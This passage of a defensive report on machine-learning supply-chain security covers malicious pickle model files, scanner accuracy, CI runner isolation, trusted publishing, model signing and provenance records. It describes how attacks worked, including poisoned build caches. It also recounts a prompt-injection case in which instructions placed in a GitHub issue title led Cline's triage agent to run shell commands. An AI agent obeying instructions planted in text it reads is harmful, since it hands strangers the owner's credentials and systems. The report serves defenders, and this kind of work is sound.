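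5. A stop instruction ends the process, and Python returns the item on top of the stack as the finished model.

Legitimate models need the fourth step because they contain objects that Python can rebuild only by calling a function, such as one that turns stored bytes into a table of weights. But the file specifies which function to call, so an attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands. The command runs before the user receives the model, with the same rights as the program that loaded the file. For the support team, that means access to the customer data and credentials on the runner. The model may then work normally, so nobody has a reason to suspect it.

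Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores a model's weights without executable instructions. The file begins with the length of its header. The header lists each table of weights with its name, number type, dimensions and position in the file, and the weights themselves follow. To load a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at two bytes each, the loader checks that the header assigns it exactly 33,554,432 bytes and copies them into memory. The format has no way to name a function for the loader to call. Kellas and colleagues report that the format has also passed independent security audits.

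### What a safe weights file leaves open

A safetensors file can still hold weights with a backdoor. It also usually comes with other files, and some of these can do harm.

Some models need their own Python code because Hugging Face's Transformers library does not support their design. The publisher puts this code in the model's repository, and Transformers runs it if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option. The code can do anything a pickle file could. Qwen3-8B works with the library's own code, so the support team can leave the option off. A team that needs custom code should read it and pin the version it read.

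Chat templates are easier to overlook. A template is a short program that combines the system's instructions and the user's messages into the text the model reads. It is stored in the model's settings or inside a GGUF file. Someone who edits it can add an instruction to every conversation without changing the weights. A malicious template may also exploit flaws in the program that runs it. In 2024 developers fixed a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a Python package for running GGUF models, that let such a template run commands on the user's machine. The support team should compare the template with the publisher's original, and again after converting the model.

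Any program that reads a complicated file may contain bugs, and an attacker could use a malformed model file to exploit one and crash the loader or take control of it. Updating the loader is the main defence, which is another reason not to leave a pinned version unexamined for years.

Model downloads may also include pickle files alongside safe ones. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with a pickle file for the training settings. A policy of using safetensors therefore needs a download rule that excludes pickle files.

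### How common pickle files still are

Kellas and colleagues counted file formats on Hugging Face at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025, in repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of these repositories contained a pickle file, and 21% had models only in that format. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. Many of these repositories also offered a safetensors version, and the figures don't show which files users downloaded.

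*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) later found a much lower share. Of 10,023 repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle files. But the study covered only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, whereas Kellas and colleagues included older ones, so the two figures don't show that use fell from 45% to 9% in about a year. The low share does suggest that most publishers of new popular models now avoid the format, while users continue to download the old ones. Qin and colleagues still found recent pickle files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

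### How often scanners are wrong

A scanner examines a model file and warns about suspicious content. Most scanners read the pickle instructions without running them and check the functions they name against a list. A list of forbidden functions misses dangerous ones that nobody has added, while a list of permitted functions raises alarms about harmless models that use something unusual. A scanner may also read a file differently from the framework that later loads it, so the code it checks is not the code that runs.

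Kellas and colleagues assembled 252 harmless and 84 malicious files to compare several tools. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) used the same files to test other tools, including Ali and Case's own ModelShield. ModelShield runs each model in a closed environment and monitors its effects on the operating system. The table also includes two restricted loaders, which refuse a file instead of warning about it.

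| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed, of 84 | Harmless files flagged or blocked, of 252 | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 9 | 16 | Kellas and colleagues |
| PickleScan | Forbidden and permitted functions | 5 | 16 | Ali and Case |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden functions and known flaws | 2 | 91 | Ali and Case |
| ModelShield | Behaviour while running | 37 | 0 | Ali and Case |
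| PyTorch weights-only loader | Restricted loading, one fixed list | 0 | 95 | Kellas and colleagues |
| PickleBall | Restricted loading, a list for each library | 0 | 51 | Kellas and colleagues |

ModelShield's 37 misses are less serious than they look, because in 23 of them the file ran unwanted code that only did something the tool counts as harmless, such as printing a message. Whether these are misses depends on what "malicious" means. A researcher looking for criminals might ignore them, but the support team would want to refuse any model that runs unexplained code. The set also contains at least one labelling error, since Ali and Case examined one of the 84 "malicious" files and found it harmless, as did Qin and colleagues.

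Qin and colleagues tested scanners on a larger set of 1,051 files, which includes nearly all of those above. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, missed none of the malicious files it could read but flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. ModelScan flagged 4.9% of the harmless files but missed 8.4% of the malicious ones, and it could not finish analyzing 218 files. A team has to decide what its pipeline does with files the scanner cannot analyze, because treating them as clean could let malicious files into the build.

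Their own scanner, DITTO, works out how a file would use each suspicious function and asks a language model whether that use is legitimate. It missed no malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. The result depends on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, mostly obvious demonstrations that did no real damage. An attacker might also write text into the file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted one such attempt, which is too little evidence to rely on.

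Malicious files are rare on a real hub, so false alarms soon outnumber true ones. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious ones, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. Four conventional scanners detected between 29% and 93% of these 41, but that comparison favours ModelShield, which had found them. For a fairer test, Ali and Case ran all four scanners on 10,000 of the models and inspected every warning by hand. Only 8 of the 565 flagged models were malicious, and ModelShield had detected 5 of the 8. An engineer would have had to check about 70 flagged models for each malicious one. Even DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7% would mean around 70 false alarms in 10,000 harmless models, if the rate held outside the test set.

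People stop reading warnings after enough false alarms. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the recent pickle files in Qin and colleagues' survey "unsafe", and the researchers found all 21 harmless. A "Safe" label can also be wrong. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face marked two malicious test files as "Safe" because none of its scanners supported their format, Skops. The files should have been labelled "Not scanned".

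### Loaders that refuse

A restricted loader runs pickle instructions but allows only the functions on its list. It doesn't need to recognise an attack, because any function not on the list stops the load. PyTorch includes such a loader, which has been the default since version 2.6. Its list suits models that PyTorch itself produces. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories with only pickle models and found that 15.4% contained at least one model that the loader would reject. Some libraries therefore turn the loader off. Flair, a text-analysis library, does so to load its own models, so its users lose the protection without choosing to.

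PickleBall tries to give users no reason to turn the protection off. It reads the source code of the library that made the model to identify the functions a harmless model of that type needs. This analysis takes a median of 14 seconds and is necessary only when the library changes. While loading a model, PickleBall replaces every other function with an empty stand-in and raises an error only if something tries to use the stand-in, so a model with leftover training details can still load. PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless files, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's loader, and blocked all 84 malicious files.

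It still rejected 36 of 51 models made with one popular image-recognition library, and the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the sixteen libraries before their analysis tool could process it. They also have not ruled out that an attacker could build something harmful out of permitted functions, although they know of no such attack.

These measurements support a strict order of preference. The support team should accept safetensors and refuse pickle, and it can still use Qwen because the weights are published as safetensors. A team that depends on an older pickle model should use a restricted loader and, if the model loads, save it again as safetensors. Scanners can provide an additional warning, but a clean result is a poor reason to load a pickle file without restrictions.

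### Lookalike names and reused names

Attackers can get people to load a malicious file by disguising it as a well-known model. One upload that Ali and Case found was labelled as a Qwen2 model with about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was only 10.2 kilobytes and gave the attacker remote control of the machine that loaded it. It was downloaded 108 times in the three days before they detected it, though some of these downloads may have been automated. A script that compares the file's size with the size implied by the model's settings would have rejected it immediately. Other malicious uploads posed as versions of Llama and MiniLM.

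The support team can avoid most lookalikes by copying the account name from the publisher's website and never choosing a model from search results. It should apply the same rule to packages, especially if an AI coding agent writes the installation commands. Real Python warns that agents can make up a package name and then install it, and an attacker may register such a name in advance.

Even a correct model name can later point to the wrong model. A publisher may delete or rename its account, and if the hub lets someone else take the old name, every script that still uses it will download from the new owner. To prevent this, the team can include a commit identifier in the download request. This is a fingerprint that the hub's version-control system computes for each saved state of a repository. The new owner's repository will not contain that commit, so the download will fail. If the team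 also keeps a copy of the model and its digest in the company's own storage, the build can still run.

### Bills of materials

When a component turns out to be malicious, a company has to find out quickly which of its systems contain it. A bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components like the one the Cyber Resilience Act will require, helps it do this. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both began with ordinary software, but CycloneDX added machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added models and datasets in 2024.

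For the support model, the list would give each package with its version and digest, the exact Qwen3-8B files, the snapshot of customer requests, and the licences. CycloneDX also has fields for a model's task, design, training datasets, test results and known limitations. SPDX can record how a dataset was collected, its known biases and whether it contains sensitive personal information. If researchers report that textclean 2.4.1 steals credentials, the team can search its lists for that version and know within minutes which models to rebuild and which keys to replace.

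The discovery in LAION-5B showed the need for such records. The Stanford researchers recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but according to Cesarano and Monperrus, no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it. Lists for individual models would have solved only part of the problem, because a model may descend from several others through fine-tuning or merging. Tracing a model back to the dataset works only if every developer in the chain published a list that refers precisely to the one before.

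A bill of materials is also only a claim by its author. A supplier can leave out a dataset it doesn't want to disclose. A list made in good faith can also be wrong if the tool that produced it read the project's declared requirements and the build installed something else. The support team can check part of a list by recomputing the digests of the files it received, and can make its own lists more reliable by having the build service record what it installed. Training data is much harder to check because nobody can identify it from the weights. A signature on the list would show who made the claim, but not that the claim is true. Meiklejohn and colleagues want publishers to prove properties of the datasets they used. Until they do, a buyer who needs to know what data a model was trained on has to rely on the supplier's word or on a contract that penalizes false statements.

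## How should the machines that build and train models be isolated?

Some malicious packages will pass every check made before they enter the build. The damage they do depends largely on the runner that installs them. A package's code runs with the same rights as the job, so it can usually read any credential the job can read and send it anywhere the machine can connect.

Runners execute strangers' code while holding keys, which makes them valuable to attackers. In its March security roadmap, GitHub (2026) said that recent attacks targeted build automation as well as the software it builds. Most of the public cases involve GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. A project controls it with workflows, files that specify which jobs to run and which event starts them.

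### Two attacks on machine-learning projects

PyTorch's developers ran some of their jobs on self-hosted runners, which are machines that a project supplies and maintains itself. GitHub deletes its own runners after one job, but a self-hosted runner may run many jobs in a row, as DevClass explains. GitHub recommends using self-hosted runners only with private repositories, and PyTorch's repository is public.

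In research published in January 2024, John Stawinski and Adnan Khan showed that a stranger could run commands on PyTorch's self-hosted runners, the machines that carry out its GitHub jobs. They first corrected a typing error in PyTorch's repository, which made them contributors. GitHub then ran the jobs for their later proposals without approval (Willison, *14th January 2024*, 2024), and those jobs could include their own commands. A self-hosted runner set up with the default steps also keeps its state between jobs, SecurityWeek notes, so an intruder can stay on the machine and wait for a job with better credentials.

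PyTorch's workflows used many credentials, including an Amazon key for uploading files and two GitHub access tokens, according to the researchers' account. Praetorian, which employed Stawinski, one of the two researchers, says the attack would have let them add code to PyTorch's main branch and upload malicious releases. Legit Security reports that the two also found vulnerabilities in the TensorFlow and Microsoft DeepSpeed projects. PyTorch's problem had been dealt with before the research was published, and no criminal is known to have exploited it.

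In December 2024 an attacker got malicious code into releases of Ultralytics, a widely used image-recognition package. The code got in through the build cache, a shared store where jobs save files so that later jobs start faster. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the project's genuine workflow published the first malicious versions, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. The attacker then published two more using an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked and that the workflow could still read. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, found that the releases installed a cryptocurrency miner and that users could download them for more than 12 hours.

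### Five limits on a build job

Using a fresh machine for each job prevents an attacker from staying on the machine between jobs, as was possible on PyTorch's runners. Each runner starts from a clean image, and the build service deletes the runner afterwards, along with anything an attacker left on it. This does not stop an attacker from stealing a credential during the job. A shared cache also weakens the protection because it carries files from one machine to the next. PyPI therefore advises projects not to use shared caches when they build and publish releases. The support team would lose some time by following this advice, but it can fetch packages and the Qwen3-8B files from its own storage and check their digests each time.

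Tests and publishing belong in separate jobs. A test job may run a lot of outside code, including test tools that never become part of the product. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* recommends a publishing job with only two steps, one that fetches the finished files from a separate build job and one that uploads them. This keeps malicious test tools off the machine that holds the publishing credential. Malicious code in the build job can still alter the files, though, and the publishing job will upload the altered files.

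Each job should have only the permissions it needs. GitHub lets a project grant permissions to a whole workflow or to a single job, and PyPI recommends granting them to the single job. A project can also attach the publishing job to an environment, a named set of rules that can require a particular person's approval. GitHub suggests limiting which branches and tags may use an environment, so that a job started from an experimental branch cannot publish.

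Stored secrets have been harder to restrict. In March 2026 GitHub's secrets still applied to a whole repository or organisation, so many jobs could read credentials they did not need. GitHub planned to let owners tie a secret to one branch, environment or workflow, and to withhold it from modified workflows. It also planned to stop giving everyone who can write code the right to manage secrets. It aimed to release public previews of scoped secrets in three to six months.

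Restricting outbound network access makes it harder for malicious code to send out a stolen credential. GitHub acknowledged in its roadmap that its hosted runners could contact any address on the internet. It promised a firewall outside the runner's virtual machine, so that an attacker with full control of the runner could not change its rules. Owners would first record what their jobs connect to and then block everything else. GitHub's target for a preview was six to nine months, but Namespace already offers lists of permitted domains for the runners it rents out, according to its *Changelog #16*. An attacker could still send data through a permitted site, such as by posting a stolen credential to a public code-hosting service on the list.

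Jobs that outsiders start should have no credentials. GitHub normally enforces this for changes proposed from a fork, which is a copy of the repository under someone else's account. The exception is the pull_request_target trigger, which starts a job with the main project's rights when an outsider proposes a change. PyPI calls such events "fundamentally dangerous by design", and GitHub's planned rules would let an organisation prohibit them everywhere. Stawinski and Khan also suggested requiring approval for jobs from all outside collaborators, not only first-time ones.

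The support team could divide its own pipeline as follows. Its repository is private, but its test jobs still run packages from strangers.

| Job | Outside material it handles | Credentials | Outbound access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a proposed change | Proposed code, test tools, packages, invented support requests | None | Package mirror |
| Build the container image | Packages, base image | Write to one image store | Package mirror, image store |
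| Fine-tune and convert | Container image, Qwen3-8B, real support requests | Read one data snapshot, write to one folder | Company storage |
| Test the model | New model file, test set | Read both, write the scores | Company storage |
| Register the model | Finished file, which the job copies without loading | Write to this model's entry for 15 minutes | Model registry |

With this division, a malicious package in the fine-tuning job can still read the support requests and corrupt the new model. But it cannot send the requests to an outside server or directly add the corrupted model to the registry.

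### How trusted publishing replaces stored tokens

Projects traditionally published packages to PyPI with a token that a maintainer created there and pasted into the build service. The token worked until someone revoked it. Trusted publishing replaces this token with a credential that PyPI issues for one release and that expires within minutes. The method relies on OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service prove to another who is making a request. PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* describes how this works.

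1. A maintainer tells PyPI once which repository and workflow may publish the package, for example the workflow release.yml in the repository octo-org/example. The maintainer can also name an environment.
2. When the publishing job runs, it asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub signs a short statement that names the repository, the workflow and other details of the job.
3. The job sends this token to PyPI, which verifies GitHub's signature and compares the details with the maintainer's settings. It also checks the permanent ID number of the repository's owner, so a stranger who takes over an abandoned account name cannot publish.
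4. If everything matches, PyPI returns an upload token that works for 15 minutes and only for the packages that list this workflow.
5. The job uploads the files with the upload token.

The maintainers no longer have a long-lived token to store, rotate or accidentally print in a log. Cloud providers use similar exchanges, so the support team's runner could get temporary access to a storage folder even though the team publishes no packages.

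PyPI's check verifies which workflow is requesting permission to publish, but not whether the right person controls that workflow or whether the files are harmless. By default, anyone who can commit to the repository without review can change the publishing workflow so that it runs when they want. PyPI advises maintainers to guard the workflow as carefully as a token. It also warns that a workflow's registration belongs to the project, not to the person who created it, so a workflow that a maintainer registered can still publish after the project removes that maintainer's account.

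Identity tokens differ between build services. On GitLab, another code-hosting service, the token does not specify which job requested it, so any job in the registered pipeline can obtain one, including a test job that runs outside code. PyPI also cannot detect when a deleted GitLab account name has a new owner. Larson advises package stores to check details specific to each build service, because the standard fields are not enough.

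On 11 May 2026 an attacker exploited the remaining weakness to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, in about six minutes. Debian's *CVE-2026-45321* records that the versions went out under TanStack's genuine trusted-publisher identity and that the attacker had not modified the publishing workflow. The attacker combined the dangerous trigger with a poisoned cache and took the identity token from the runner's memory. A 15-minute limit on credentials gives little protection against an attack this fast. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the same wave reached AI packages on PyPI, including mistralai and guardrails-ai.

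Trusted publishing is still worth adopting, because it would have prevented the second half of the Ultralytics attack if the project had also deleted its old token. A team that switches to trusted publishing should therefore revoke its stored tokens on the same day. Investigators could also tell from the publishing records that the first malicious releases had come through the workflow, and the absence of such records for the second pair pointed to a stolen token.

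### What PyPI's 14-day limit adds

A PyPI release can contain many files, such as one for each operating system and Python version, and maintainers used to be able to add files years after the release. Someone with a stolen token could therefore have added a malicious file to an old version that users already trusted. A team that pinned textclean 2.4.1 by version number, without a digest, might have installed the new file.

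In July 2026 PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains that the idea dated from January 2024 but stalled because some projects used late uploads to support new Python versions. The discussion resumed in March 2026 after attackers compromised the packages LiteLLM and Telnyx. PyPI's staff then measured how disruptive a limit would be and found that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after the release.

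The change is a precaution, as PyPI knew of no attack that had used this opening. PyPI also tells users not to rely on the behaviour yet, because they have no standard way to confirm that a release is closed. An attacker who controls a project can still publish a new version, which is how the attacks on Ultralytics and TanStack worked, so the limit protects teams that already pin exact versions but does almost nothing for those that accept any new release.

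### Graphics processors, clusters and notebooks

Machine-learning teams tend to run one job after another on the same machine, as PyTorch did, instead of following the rule of one fresh machine per job. Idle graphics processors are expensive, and a new machine may need many minutes to install drivers, fetch a container image and copy a large model. When a machine is reused, files, background programs and downloaded models can survive from one job to the next.

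A team can replace the software between jobs while keeping the same hardware, either by restarting the machine from a clean image or by running each job in a new virtual machine with direct access to the graphics processor. A new container starts faster but separates jobs less well, because containers on one machine share the core of the operating system. In early February, GitHub (2026) released a preview of a tool that lets teams automatically create and remove self-hosted runners on virtual machines, containers or physical servers. This makes single-use runners more practical for teams that own their processors. To avoid copying Qwen3-8B for each job, the support team could keep the model on a separate disk that jobs can read but not change.

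If a machine has to persist, the team can at least restrict which repositories use it. ConSol describes runner groups, a GitHub setting that makes a machine available only to chosen repositories. The support team could reserve its fine-tuning machine for the training repository, so that test jobs from the company's other repositories never run on it.

Long training runs are harder to protect in this way. A two-hour fine-tuning job can end with a clean restart, but a large model may train for months, and an intruder on one of its machines can stay that long. Short-lived credentials also help less, because the intruder can keep renewing them until the job ends. The team can limit the harm by allowing the job to save new copies of the weights but not to delete or overwrite earlier ones, so that a clean copy from before the intrusion remains available.

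Shared clusters also create a network risk, because software that coordinates training across many machines often accepts connections from any machine on the same network. PyTorch's system for passing data between machines does not authenticate connections or encrypt messages, and its developers advise users to keep it on an internal network. Ray, an open-source program that distributes Python work over a cluster, runs the code it receives, and its documentation also calls for a trusted network. In 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had taken over Ray clusters reachable from the internet. Ray's developers have since added access tokens.

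Each training job should have its own section of the network, where only that job's machines can connect to one another. The cluster's control page should require a login, even for staff. A company firewall is not enough, because an attacker may already be inside it on an employee's compromised machine.

Notebooks are often the easiest place for an attacker to get in. A notebook is a document in which a data scientist writes and runs code a few lines at a time, usually with access to real data. The work is exploratory, so people install packages by hand and request more data than they end up needing. OpenSSF treats this experimentation as a separate stage before the automated pipeline. If a notebook server shares a network with the cluster and holds the team's storage keys, a malicious package installed for a quick test could reach everything the fine-tuning job can.

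The support team could give notebooks a sample of requests with names and account numbers removed, and withhold credentials for the registry. Data scientists would commit any work worth keeping to the repository as a script, and the pipeline would rerun it on a clean machine. They may find this slow, and some will copy the full dataset to get their work done. The team should provide approved access to the full data that expires after a few days.

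Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose that each model or package come with a list of the permissions it needs, covering the network, files and graphics processors, which software checks before admitting it. They have not yet tested the idea. A file of weights should need no network access, so a request for it would be a useful warning.

Machines that evaluate models need the same network limits as machines that build them, because misconfigured test environments in 2026 let models reach real outside systems. One example is what Willison (2026) called OpenAI's accidental cyberattack on Hugging Face.

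### AI agents that read strangers' text

Some projects now run AI agents inside their build service to sort bug reports, examine failed builds or update documentation. GitHub opened a public preview of such agents in June 2026, according to its *actions Archives*. These agents read text from strangers, and that text may contain instructions that the model follows as if they came from its owner. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the agent can also run commands, a stranger can use prompt injection to run commands through it.

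This happened at Cline, which makes an open-source AI coding assistant. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude to sort the reports that users filed on GitHub. The agent could run shell commands on the runner, and anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, so an attacker could make the agent run commands by putting the right instructions in a report's title.

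The agent's job could read the repository and write to bug reports, but it could not change code or publish anything. However, it shared a cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. GitHub removes entries from a cache that exceeds 10 gigabytes, so an attacker could fill it until GitHub removed the genuine entries, then save altered files under the names that the nightly job expected. The nightly job would load those files while holding the publishing credentials. Khan adds in *Clinejection* that these credentials had the same access as those for Cline's main releases.

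Khan, one of the two researchers behind the PyTorch work, had reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but someone deleted the wrong token for npm, the public store of JavaScript packages. The page the team used to check its work did not show the exposed token, so the team saw no problem. On 17 February an unknown person used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. This version stayed available for about eight hours. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that the attacker had found Khan's public test of the flaw before he announced the flaw.

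Cline found no other change in the package and considers the harm low, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program. The same token could have delivered something much worse. The attack depended on a poisoned cache, 14 months after the Ultralytics attack had shown the danger. The TanStack attacker used the same technique three months later. Trusted publishing has become more common since 2024, but many projects evidently still let their least trusted jobs share a cache with their release jobs.

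Cline has since stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials and has replaced its npm tokens with short-lived ones. After revoking a credential, its staff now test whether the credential still works. Any future agent in its pipeline will have read access but will not be able to run shell commands.

That last restriction is more reliable than telling the agent to ignore instructions in bug reports, because a model may not follow that instruction. A project can often design the task so that security doesn't depend on the model following it. To sort reports, for example, the agent can run without credentials and return one label from a fixed list. An ordinary script then checks that the label is on the list and applies it. A successful prompt injection would mislabel the report.

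An agent that repairs failed builds needs more freedom, and it can encounter hostile text even if outsiders cannot file reports, because build logs include whatever the installed packages print. The support team could run the agent on a fresh runner with no credentials, no shared cache and access only to the package mirror and the model provider. The agent would submit its repair as a proposed change, which the pipeline would treat like one from an outsider. Tests would run without access to secrets, and a colleague would read the change before accepting it.

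## How can a user tell who made a model and from what?

Someone who downloads a model cannot see the runners that built it or tell how well the publisher isolated them. This applies to the support team when it downloads Qwen3-8B, and to any other department that loads the team's fine-tuned model. As evidence, publishers can supply a signature, which ties the files to a person or program, and a provenance record, which lists the code, data and earlier models that went into them.

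### One signature for the whole model

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenSSF's format for signing models, in which a single signature covers the weights, settings, tokenizer and any other files in the model's folder.

1. The publisher's signing tool computes a digest of every file.
2. The tool writes a manifest, a list of the files with their digests.
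3. It signs the manifest and saves the manifest, the signature and the material for checking them in a separate file, usually called model.sig.
4. Before loading the model, the user's tool checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the digests of the files on disk, and compares them with the list. Verification succeeds only if everything matches.

Because the signature is in its own file, the method works with any model format. A publisher could instead sign each file separately, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could then combine signed files that were never meant to go together. An attacker could do the same on purpose, for example by pairing new weights with an old tokenizer that has a known flaw. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* notes that its attack on wrappers and metadata fails if the publisher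 signs the entire bundle and the user verifies all of it when running the model. It adds that publishers on open hubs rarely sign the entire bundle.

Signing takes little time for most models. Meiklejohn and colleagues used a server with 128 virtual processors and split large files into one-gigabyte pieces so that it could hash several pieces at once. Llama-3.1-8B, at 30 gigabytes, took 1.5 seconds to hash and sign. Llama-3.1-405B, at 2,276 gigabytes, took about 32 minutes, because hashing slows sharply when the files no longer fit in memory. A user who verifies the model has to repeat the hashing, but the other checks add about six milliseconds.

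### Signing without a key to keep

With ordinary signing, the publisher must guard a private key for years, and users must find the matching public key. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes both tasks by using a new key for each signature. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe how this process works.

1. The publisher's program generates a pair of keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking.
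2. The publisher logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft, and receives an identity token. An automated job can use a token from its build service, as in trusted publishing.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the publisher's identity. The certificate is typically valid for ten minutes.
4. The program signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log.
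5. Rekor adds an entry and returns proof that the entry is in the log. The program no longer needs the private key and can delete it.

Engineers call this keyless signing, although a key exists for a few minutes. A user can still verify the model years later because the log entry has a timestamp, and the tool checks whether the certificate was valid at that time.

Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It computes a digest of each entry, combines the digests in pairs, and repeats this until one digest, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in a log of a million, Rekor supplies only about 20 digests, from which the user's tool can recompute the root. If someone altered or deleted an old entry, the root would change, and anyone who had kept an earlier root could detect it.

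Anyone with an account at an approved identity provider can sign a model and get an entry in Rekor, the public log. Rekor lets publishers notice signatures they never made, as do the website-certificate logs that followed the 2011 attack on the certificate issuer DigiNotar. The log also makes it harder to give one victim a malicious version of a model, since that version needs its own public entry.

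The support team may not want the public to know when it releases an internal model or who signed it. In that case, it can use OMS with a private Sigstore service or an ordinary key. The team would then have to monitor its own records, because outsiders could not see them.

### A model with three files

Suppose the support company signs its model through Google as releases@example.com. The manifest lists three files. Their digests here are invented and shortened, but real ones usually have 64 characters.

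| File | Digest in the signed manifest |
|---|---|
| config.json | 4b1c… |
| tokenizer.json | 9e07… |
| model.safetensors | d352… |

If someone changes one byte of the weights, the user's tool computes a different digest for model.safetensors, and verification fails. An attacker could write the new digest into the manifest, but then the signature would no longer match the manifest. Verification also fails if a file is missing. When Red Hat deleted config.json from a signed copy of IBM's Granite model, the tool reported "Signature mismatch".

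If someone adds a file, perhaps a pickle file that a loader without safeguards might open, the three original digests still match, but verification fails because the new file is not in the manifest. Users sometimes need exceptions. For example, IBM tells people who verify Granite models to skip two version-control items. The signing tool can also ignore every unlisted file, but the added pickle file would then pass. A team that uses this setting should make sure its loader opens only the files in the manifest.

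Suppose a stranger replaces all three files with a different model, makes a new manifest and signs it through Sigstore as stranger@example.net. The digests match, the signature is valid, the certificate is genuine and the log contains the entry. The user can detect the replacement only by comparing the signer's identity with the one they expected.

| What happened to the model | The tool accepts any valid signature | The tool accepts only releases@example.com, confirmed by Google |
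|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Passes | Passes |
| One byte changed | Fails | Fails |
| A file added | Fails | Fails |
| A stranger replaced and signed everything | Passes | Fails |

The OMS command for checking a Sigstore signature includes both the expected identity and the identity provider. The provider matters because a different one might confirm the same email address after a weaker check. With ordinary keys, the signature file can include the signer's public key, so a script that uses whatever key it finds there will accept anyone's signature.

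The user also needs a trustworthy source for the expected identity. If the support team copied the identity from the page that offers the model, an attacker who controlled that page could change both. The team should take the identity from the publisher's website once and store it in its own repository, where changing it requires a colleague's approval.

### What a provenance record contains

A signature identifies who signed a model, but not what data or code went into it. In 2023 Google proposed treating training as a kind of build and describing it with SLSA's provenance records. These records are a type of attestation, a signed statement about an artifact.

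SLSA's *Software attestations* recommends in-toto as a common format for these statements. An in-toto statement contains the digests of the artifacts it describes, the statement's type, and its content. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the content of a provenance statement is the builder's identity, the build instructions, their parameters, the environment variables, and the digests of dependencies. OMS also uses the in-toto format for its manifest, so software can match a model's signature to its provenance record by comparing the digests in each.

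A record of a training run needs a few more details than one for an ordinary build. Tan and colleagues propose most of the fields in the following table. The examples are for the support model.

| Field | Example | What a user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source commit | The saved state of the training repository, 8c41… | Check that the approved script ran |
| Data digests | The snapshot of support requests, 5d90… | Find every model trained on a poisoned snapshot |
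| Base model | Qwen3-8B, with the digest of its manifest | Find every model that inherits a flaw |
| Software environment | Digests of the container image and lock file | Find models built with a compromised package |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size, random seeds | Spot a run that differed from the plan |
| Hardware | Processor type and driver version | Help explain why a repeated run gives different weights |
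| Builder | The company's training workflow | Decide whether to believe the other fields |
| Output digests | The three files above | Check that the record belongs to this model |

Some of this information is commercially sensitive. Tan and colleagues suggest recording only digests of the settings and hardware details, so that a developer can reveal the details later and show that they match the digests. A digest hides very little when only a few values are likely, because an outsider can compute the digest of every common batch size and see which matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random value to the settings before computing the digest.

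### How far to believe the record

An engineer could fabricate an entire provenance record by hand. SLSA's build levels describe how hard a record is to falsify. Version 1.2 of the specification, approved in November 2025, keeps the levels that version 1.0 introduced in 2023.

| Level | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Users have no record to check |
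| Build L1 | A provenance record exists | Anyone who handles the record can alter or invent it |
| Build L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | A malicious build step may be able to interfere with the platform |
| Build L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from build steps | Someone breaks into the platform, or the source or data is malicious |

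If the support team fine-tunes on an engineer's workstation and writes down the details afterwards, it reaches L1. L2 requires a hosted build service that runs the job and signs the record itself. L3 also requires that the training script cannot read the signing key and that one job cannot put false files in a cache that another job uses. The attackers of Ultralytics and Cline put false files in such a cache.

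These levels are harder to reach when training needs graphics processors. Google noted in 2023 that existing SLSA-enabled services, such as GitHub Actions, suited training jobs that did not need them, and that SLSA needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models. The build levels also do not rate the data, so an L3 record can accurately list a poisoned data snapshot.

### Comparing the record with what the user expected

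Suppose a stranger copies the support company's training repository, adds a backdoor to the data and trains a model on the same hosted build service. The service will correctly record the stranger's repository as the source and sign the record with its own key. A user who checks only that the model has valid L3 provenance would accept the backdoored model.

The user therefore has to decide in advance what the record should contain. For the support model, the company's serving team could require all of the following:

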